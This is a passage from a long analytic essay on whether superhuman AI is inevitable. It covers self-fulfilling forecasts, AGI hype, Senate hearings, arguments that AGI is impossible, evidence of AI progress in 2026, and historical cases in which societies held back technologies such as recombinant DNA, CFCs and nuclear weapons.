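If developers do best by copying one another, a confident forecast can change what happens. The classic example is from chipmaking. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Chipmakers adopted this timetable because they expected their rivals to keep to it, not because a law of physics set it. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the equipment and materials it would need by each date, so suppliers could invest years ahead, expecting the rest of the industry to be ready.

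Sociologists of expectations, among them Harro van Lente, study how a promise of this kind becomes a requirement. Once funders and competitors have accepted the promise, an engineer who falls short of it is considered behind schedule. But belief can't keep every trend going. Processor clock speeds had also risen for decades, and they levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot.

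The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a case where expectations for AI were not met. The Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the programme, hoping for broad advances in AI and fearing that Japan would get there first. It failed even by its own standards. Expectations can direct money and effort towards a goal, but the goal also has to be achievable.

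AI Now thinks that talk of AGI also ends discussion. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything seems more important than any present harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about the climate impact of data centres. He reasoned that people aren't organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build the AI that will. Such talk also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use, and it presents workers such as nurses as casualties of a great change when they could help to design it.

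This puts AI Now at odds with Aguirre, although both deny that AGI is inevitable. AI Now holds that warnings about human extinction also advertise AI, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. The warnings could still be correct even if they help the industry's marketing. Aguirre's plan requires governments to take AI's power seriously. In 2025 AI Now described the models of the day as shallow, but models have improved rapidly since then, which favours Aguirre.

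*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how the promise of AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype concerns a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so hardly anyone can check it. A vague promise also survives failure better than a specific one, such as a promise of insulin, because its backers can attach it to something new. Belsunces Gonçalves links this to venture capital, which rewards founders for big promises because investors fund companies that have no profits yet. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at the time the largest funding round by a private technology start-up.

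In this account, AGI has to seem close enough to justify spending now but distant enough that nobody has to answer for its absence. Altman's September 2024 forecast that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away fits well, since 3,000 days is a little over eight years and the forecast would not clearly have failed after nine. But in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, which is soon enough to check. Deep hype therefore describes claims that AGI will eventually arrive better than claims that it will arrive soon. Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on a selection of public statements, which are good evidence that AI leaders make enormous promises but can't show how much of the investment came from those promises and how much from products that people were already paying for.

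In *The sound of inevitability*, the technology writer Renner calls the kind of rhetoric that James O'Sullivan criticised "inevitabilism", a term borrowed from Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of the technology business. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that if technology leaders stopped calling AI inevitable, they would struggle to raise the money for computing power and energy, and AI would become less inevitable.

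Having an interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong, but the forecast should be checked against the evidence. Critics have interests too. Lovely, for example, is writing a book about how to stop the AI industry's race to replace people. If jodi7768 is right about the money, AGI becomes more likely as more investors believe it is inevitable. That still doesn't make it inevitable, because investors can lose confidence.

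### The genie in the Senate

Leach looked for the effect of such talk on legislators. She analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes, including inevitability. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." His reason was that AI resembled a gold rush with too few law enforcers, although senators can themselves make laws to govern it.

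Leach infers that the senators got these ideas from the industry. The order of events doesn't fit this very well, because Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally only at the third. Both probably picked up a common phrase elsewhere. At the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed a pause, two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for one. Blumenthal still tried to control AI, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence. His belief that nobody would pause AI seems to have narrowed the options he considered without making him passive.

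Leach also finds a contradiction like e/acc's in the industry's case, which says that AI is unstoppable but that strict regulation would stall it. A company can avoid the contradiction by saying that strict rules would only drive AI out of America, but that doesn't support the claim that countries acting together couldn't slow it down.

### How people respond to certainty

Psychologists have tested how people respond when they learn that something they dislike is certain. Some experiments had found that people talk themselves into liking a restriction, while others had found that they rebel and value the lost freedom more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected that the response depended on whether the restriction was certain.

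In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided on lower limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third read that the change would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain liked it more, and those told it was only likely liked it less, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Only students who drove often showed these effects.

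In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. For half of them the ban was in the United States, and for the other half it was in India, where it would not affect them. People said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when the American ban was certain, and more when officials might still reject it, even if the chance of rejection was small. The ban in India had no such effects, so participants weren't just inferring from the government's confidence that a ban was a good idea.

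If people respond to AI in the same way, calling superhuman AI "inevitable" would lead them to accept it, while calling it "very likely" would lead them to resist it. Laurin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the uprisings in the Middle East at the time, when citizens who had put up with a regime saw that others like it could fall. But the experiments were small, with about 25 to 32 people in each group, and they measured opinions rather than actions. Also, a government can make a speed limit certain by passing it, but a chief executive who calls AGI inevitable has no such authority, and listeners may not believe the claim.

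Laurin later looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that she surveyed 29 San Franciscans just before a ban on plastic water bottles in 2014 and 50 the following week, and that the second group viewed the ban more favourably. With so few people, chance differences between the groups could explain much of this result. She then studied smokers in Ontario around the time the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that she again found more acceptance once the ban was in force. The effect varies with the issue, though. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe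 v. Wade, but opinion moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

Young Americans have so far become more negative about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought it did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024, even as familiarity with AI rose in every age group. Many things besides talk of inevitability affect this trend, including worries about jobs, but simple resignation would produce the opposite trend.

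In an experiment closer to the AI debate, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines made people slightly more worried about their work but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Menon and Zhang varied the date but not the certainty, so their result is better evidence about the effect of claiming that AI will arrive soon than about the effect of claiming that resistance is futile. It does suggest that a forecast alone has little influence on what people want from government.

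*Wired to fail?* (2026), a climate study, describes a more direct test of whether fatalism is self-fulfilling. One group reads that human evolution has left people unable to deal with distant threats such as climate change, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. The study then compares how fatalistic the groups are and how strongly they believe that people can succeed together. The design would transfer easily to AI, with Mechanize's essay as the first text and Lovely's as the second.

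## The argument that superhuman AI may be out of reach

Lovely and Mechanize's founders disagree about whether people can refuse superhuman AI, but both assume that somebody could build it. The argument that nobody can, if correct, would make their disagreement moot. It directly challenges eventual arrival, one of the four claims in "inevitable". A milder version, that superhuman AI is possible but far off, challenges only early arrival.

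The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) sort the debate into two camps in *Making AI Inevitable*. "Transformationalists" expect AGI to arrive and remake society. Some, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, are certain of it, while others, such as Bostrom, think it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. "Skeptics" doubt that AI will meet these expectations. Some make their own long-range forecasts and reach less dramatic conclusions, while others think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

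### Three questions behind the forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree less about the machines than about three questions that science can't settle. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone would recognise it if it did. They say the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn hold that intelligence comes only from biological evolution, which would mean that engineers can't produce it in silicon.

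Whether AGI is out of reach depends on how it is defined. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, found that some definitions require human-like mental processes and others require only results. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. A proof that machines can't think as people do would not show that they can't meet OpenAI's definition.

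The camps also disagree about how far ahead it is possible to forecast. Kurzweil draws a single curve from the Big Bang through the first brains to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while Acemoglu declines to forecast AI's economic effects beyond ten years. One discouraging precedent for long-range forecasts is the historian Henry Adams's 1909 prediction, extrapolated from the growth of coal output, that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

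Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he thinks new technologies with steeper curves keep replacing old ones, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole of human progress may be in the middle of one S-curve. Early data can't show who is right, because the two curves start out almost the same. If one quantity doubles every year from 1, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, they reach 32 and 31 after five years, 1,024 and 506 after ten, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen.

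The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to guess. Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent. Economists have better evidence of a slowdown. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so society has to keep doubling its effort to maintain the same pace.

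They conclude that anyone who expects AGI soon has to be right about all three questions, and anyone who calls it inevitable has to be certain about all three. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each answer, and treats them as independent, should be only 51 per cent sure of all three together. This is a useful warning, but they demand too much by requiring exponential progress. If AGI is a finite distance away, steady progress will also reach it, only later.

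### Can mathematics model a mind?

A businessman and a philosopher think they can settle whether machines can match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case they made in a 2022 book that AGI is impossible, however fast computers become. It runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a changing environment. Such a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, and even the range of states it can be in keeps changing.
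2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

The third premise depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bet that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Across all players, money grows by 5 per cent a round on average, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins exactly half the rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about 130 times the original stake, while a player who won half the rounds has about 0.5 per cent of the stake left.

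Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until its average error on past examples is small. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

This step proves less than Landgrebe and Smith need, because a model may succeed without a guarantee that it will. The bet is also non-ergodic, yet simple arithmetic describes it very well. They reply that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on the absence of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, but human language and behaviour contain many patterns.

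Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, which mathematicians have proved. Landgrebe and Smith rightly respond that this doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is physical, but they call Deutsch's principle a conjecture and point out that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. They are right about the measurements, but developers don't build language models by copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation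 would follow only one brain's history and couldn't predict the world around it. But no person's brain can predict the world around it either, and a simulation as capable as one person would already be AGI.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book can mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully or that no method for doing so could ever exist. They assert the second but give evidence for the first. They offer nothing like Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith replies to this kind of objection that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that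 hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

He also thinks AGI doesn't need a perfect model, just as a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument doesn't rely on perfection, and that nobody can model how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation.

Driverless cars provide evidence for both sides. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That result meets Rapaport's standard, but in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, the kind of unfamiliar situation in which Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail.

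The philosopher Simon (2023) argues that people also struggle with complex systems. Nobody can predict exactly where a hurricane will land, and people's best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. If rough models are good enough for people, they may be good enough for machines. He also distinguishes predicting a particular hurricane from simulating a realistic one. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may rule out an exact copy of a particular person's mind, but an AI developer only needs to build some system with human-level intelligence.

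### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, object that the field presents human-level AI as a "short-term inevitability", and they offer what Landgrebe and Smith lack, a formal proof. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of what people do in various situations. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* gives her generous conditions. Her data contain no errors, she can sample them without bias, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

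She doesn't need to match people very closely, either. Her program, A, must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of appropriate ones. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink, though not too quickly, as the size n of the situation's description grows. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are appropriate, guessing works 5 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The program must also be no longer than a set limit, and her method needs only a modest chance of finding it.

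The proof shows that an efficient way to solve Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone receives samples of data with yes-or-no labels. They are promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if her method repeatedly failed, they almost certainly wouldn't be. Computer scientists believe nobody can solve this problem efficiently, and if they are right, her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour grow astronomically as situations become more complex, and that any AI built in the near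 future is at best a "decoy".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe the problem as learning from data on human behaviour, but their proof lets the data follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Human data are far more orderly. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades, but it doesn't show that no method can learn human behaviour.

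Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only data that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows endless gibberish that no human would produce. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples, may not repair the proof. People have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the training data include those intermediate steps. A sound proof would also need a mathematical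 definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### The evidence of late 2026

Landgrebe and Smith think a model can't handle text unlike anything it was trained on, so they expect machines to fail on new test material. Their paper is dated October 9, 2026, three days after OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model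 Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes. The models couldn't have memorised these proofs, because nobody had found them before.

That also answers much of Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 benchmark programming problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the benchmark's reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests can't show that AGI is impossible. They could still reply that their thesis concerns open-ended life, whereas mathematics has fixed rules.

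The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model still failed on most projects, and even a perfect score wouldn't prove that it could do every job. But the result is evidence against the claim that machines can't do such work at all.

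One measure of AI progress is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. Although the figures come from one company's models predicting its own code, they make it harder to argue that the S-curve has begun to level off. Modis could still say that it will level off later.

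Skeptics who expect bottlenecks have more support than those who call AGI impossible. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users, and a single task that agents do poorly can hold up a whole project. Even so, anyone who thought in 2025 that AGI was many decades away now has good reason to expect it sooner.

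### Who pays for the progress

Rapid progress doesn't make AI's path fixed, because people chose to pay for that progress. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

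Investors can change their minds, and some already have doubts. Reuters reported that worries about financing and returns on AI spending contributed to a 5.5 per cent fall in the Nasdaq share index on November 5. Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Growth in chip sales has also slowed since 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold.

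If investment fell, developers would still have what they have already learned. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so existing abilities would probably keep spreading. New abilities would come more slowly, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Several groups often make the same discovery independently, so rivals would probably carry on if one company ran out of money, but a general loss of confidence would leave all of them with less to spend.

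## Have societies held back valuable technologies?

Garrison Lovely's examples of restraint in The Guardian include genetic engineering, human cloning and nuclear weapons. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize answer with the printing press, British machinery and computer encryption. They argue that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it. Testing that rule requires knowing, for each case, who held back, for how long and what they gave up.

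### Biologists and their own experiments

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after the feared accidents had not happened. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

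Asilomar was therefore a delay of one or two years, and little business was lost because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. It is good evidence that a small profession can stop work together while it checks for danger, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone would give up a product that was already making money.

Britain also gave up little when it limited embryo research, because scientists could not yet do the experiments it banned. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes this "fourteen-day rule", which bans experiments on human embryos more than two weeks after fertilisation. Parliament made it law in 1990, but until 2016 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to that long. Once scientists came close, some asked for a longer limit.

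Human cloning is harder for determinists to explain. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, Americans derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries ban cloning people, though no binding global treaty does, and nobody is known to have done it. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the genetic modification of people is an even stronger example. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that it could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back.

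Barnett and colleagues discount the example of cloning because its benefits would come so slowly, and they add that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They have a point, since a government that edited embryos today would wait about twenty years for the first adult worker.

The rules did not stop everyone. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment probably discouraged imitators, but it came after the births because a small team could do the work unnoticed. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so the restraint on this technology may also prove to be only a delay.

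The newest attempt to hold back a technology concerns mirror life. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each kind. In a mirror bacterium they would all be reversed, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and viruses might be unable to infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards building mirror cells, called in the journal *Science* for nobody to make a mirror bacterium. By 2026 their call had led to international conferences and proposals for a moratorium, but not to a binding treaty. The signatories thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so two years of restraint is hardly a test. Unlike in the other cases, though, researchers gave up their own goal before anyone had come near it.

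### Reactors, refrigerators and sunshades

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the first three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

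Nuclear power spread around the world from the 1950s, and then many countries turned against it. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last of them in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions lead to the loss of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. It also finds that safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.

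Limits on building reactors also slowed improvements in the technology. Engineers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, four doublings bring it down to 41 per cent of the original. Reactor costs fell in this way until about 1970. After that, countries built fewer reactors and experimented less, so reactors stayed expensive, which gave countries another reason not to build them. But France kept building, and no country had to do without electricity, because coal, gas and later renewable energy took the place of the reactors that were not built, as Mechanize's rule would predict.

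Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the clearest case of a technology that societies abandoned. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists warned that they would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first only required cuts in production, but governments later tightened it into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

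The Montreal Protocol has worked, but Lovely's claim that it "fixed the ozone layer" is premature. Scientists expect most of the layer to recover by about 2040 and the part over Antarctica about 25 years later. Two things helped the protocol succeed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was already developing replacements when it came to support international limits in 1986. CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one of them were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

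Societies have held back solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and the availability of substitutes doesn't explain why. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, and it would work within months or years. No government has done it. Climate scientists treated even research on it as taboo until a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years. Environmental groups have since blocked small outdoor experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but its safety is hard to show without experiments.

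Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards take the blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong but get little credit for one that goes well, so they tend to refuse.

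These sums are enormous, but hardly anyone could have collected them. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole bill and share the benefit with everyone else. Pfizer would have gained little from selling its vaccine two months earlier, since the demand would still have been there two months later. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it is a serious one. The cases do still show that a technology's value to humanity is not enough to get it built. Grace adds a case in which nobody was trying to hold the technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

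### Would someone else have built the atomic bomb?

The historian Philip Zelikow doubts that anyone else would have built the bomb soon, if at all, and the evidence supports him on timing. *FDR and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) describes how President Roosevelt approved the American effort in three steps between 1939 and 1942, the first of which led to very little. By early 1941 the responsible committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon.

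British scientists disagreed. Their MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, but the chairman of the American committee did not share the report with his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. He persuaded Ernest Lawrence and Vannevar Bush, two of the most influential men in American science, to take up the matter. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that without this push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. He thinks Albert Einstein's famous letter to Roosevelt mattered much less.

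Even with the push, success on that date was uncertain. HistoryNet describes the plutonium bomb as a system of fifteen components that all had to work exactly right, and calls it "far from inevitable" that scientists would solve this in time. Funding the project was also a wartime decision. Historian Alex Wellerstein says that Bush asked for $400 million in late 1942 and that the project went on to cost $2 billion (Grace 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). At its peak, it employed one American in a thousand (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

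No other country came close to this. The historian James Hershberg says in an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, so the Americans were "chasing a ghost". The Soviet Union received the MAUD report from a spy in October 1941 and did nothing with it for months. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, found that Stalin and his ministers felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test their bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). In May 1945 the head of the Soviet project was asking for 400 more people. After Hiroshima, Stalin told him to spare no expense, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

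The same history suggests that someone would eventually have built a bomb. David Holloway notes in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same line of research and that four governments made decisions about a bomb during the war. Two Soviet physicists calculated in 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for one. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have gone ahead without its spies, though more slowly.

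A later project would also have been cheaper. Ord reports that separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. After the war, small teams in America and the Soviet Union built centrifuges that separated it about 50 times more efficiently, without any fundamental discovery. If costs fell in proportion, this alone would have cut the project's budget by more than half. Countries that built reactors for electricity would have made plutonium anyway. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at once.

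Green Left's *We could have been nuke-free* (2019) summarises Peter Watson's book *Fallout* as arguing that nuclear weapons need never have existed, because Germany had given up on building them by 1942. That means the original reason for building the bomb was mistaken, but the Cold War would soon have supplied another. Zelikow is therefore probably right that different choices could have changed when the bomb was built, but wrong that they could have prevented it altogether. A delay of several years could still have spared Hiroshima.

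The German project also shows how a rumour can start a race. Werner Heisenberg wrote after the war that his government became interested in nuclear physics because it heard that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the Americans had not yet set aside any money for a bomb.

### Weapons that states gave up

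Plans to put atomic energy under international control failed soon after the Second World War. Yet most countries that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them.

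Lovely credits "deliberate statecraft", above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty helped, but many of the countries that did not build nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, could rely on American ones for protection. The United States also pressed its allies hard not to build their own. Countries with no such protector, among them Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, mostly built nuclear weapons.

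The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to a little over 12,000 at the start of 2025. Lovely attributes this largely to international agreements, and credits the mass movement for a nuclear freeze with part of the change in Ronald Reagan's attitude. The end of the Cold War must have contributed at least as much. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries gave up surplus warheads, and either could still destroy the other. The reductions are therefore better evidence that rivals can limit the number of weapons they hold than that they will give up a decisive capability.

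The ban on biological weapons was the worst failure of a treaty. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and the convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many in supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

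The countries that obeyed the ban nevertheless lost very little by doing so. The United States had no biological arsenal for those two decades and suffered no visible disadvantage, partly because it had nuclear weapons. A country gains much less by violating a ban when its rivals can do without the banned weapon.

### Presses, spinning frames and codes

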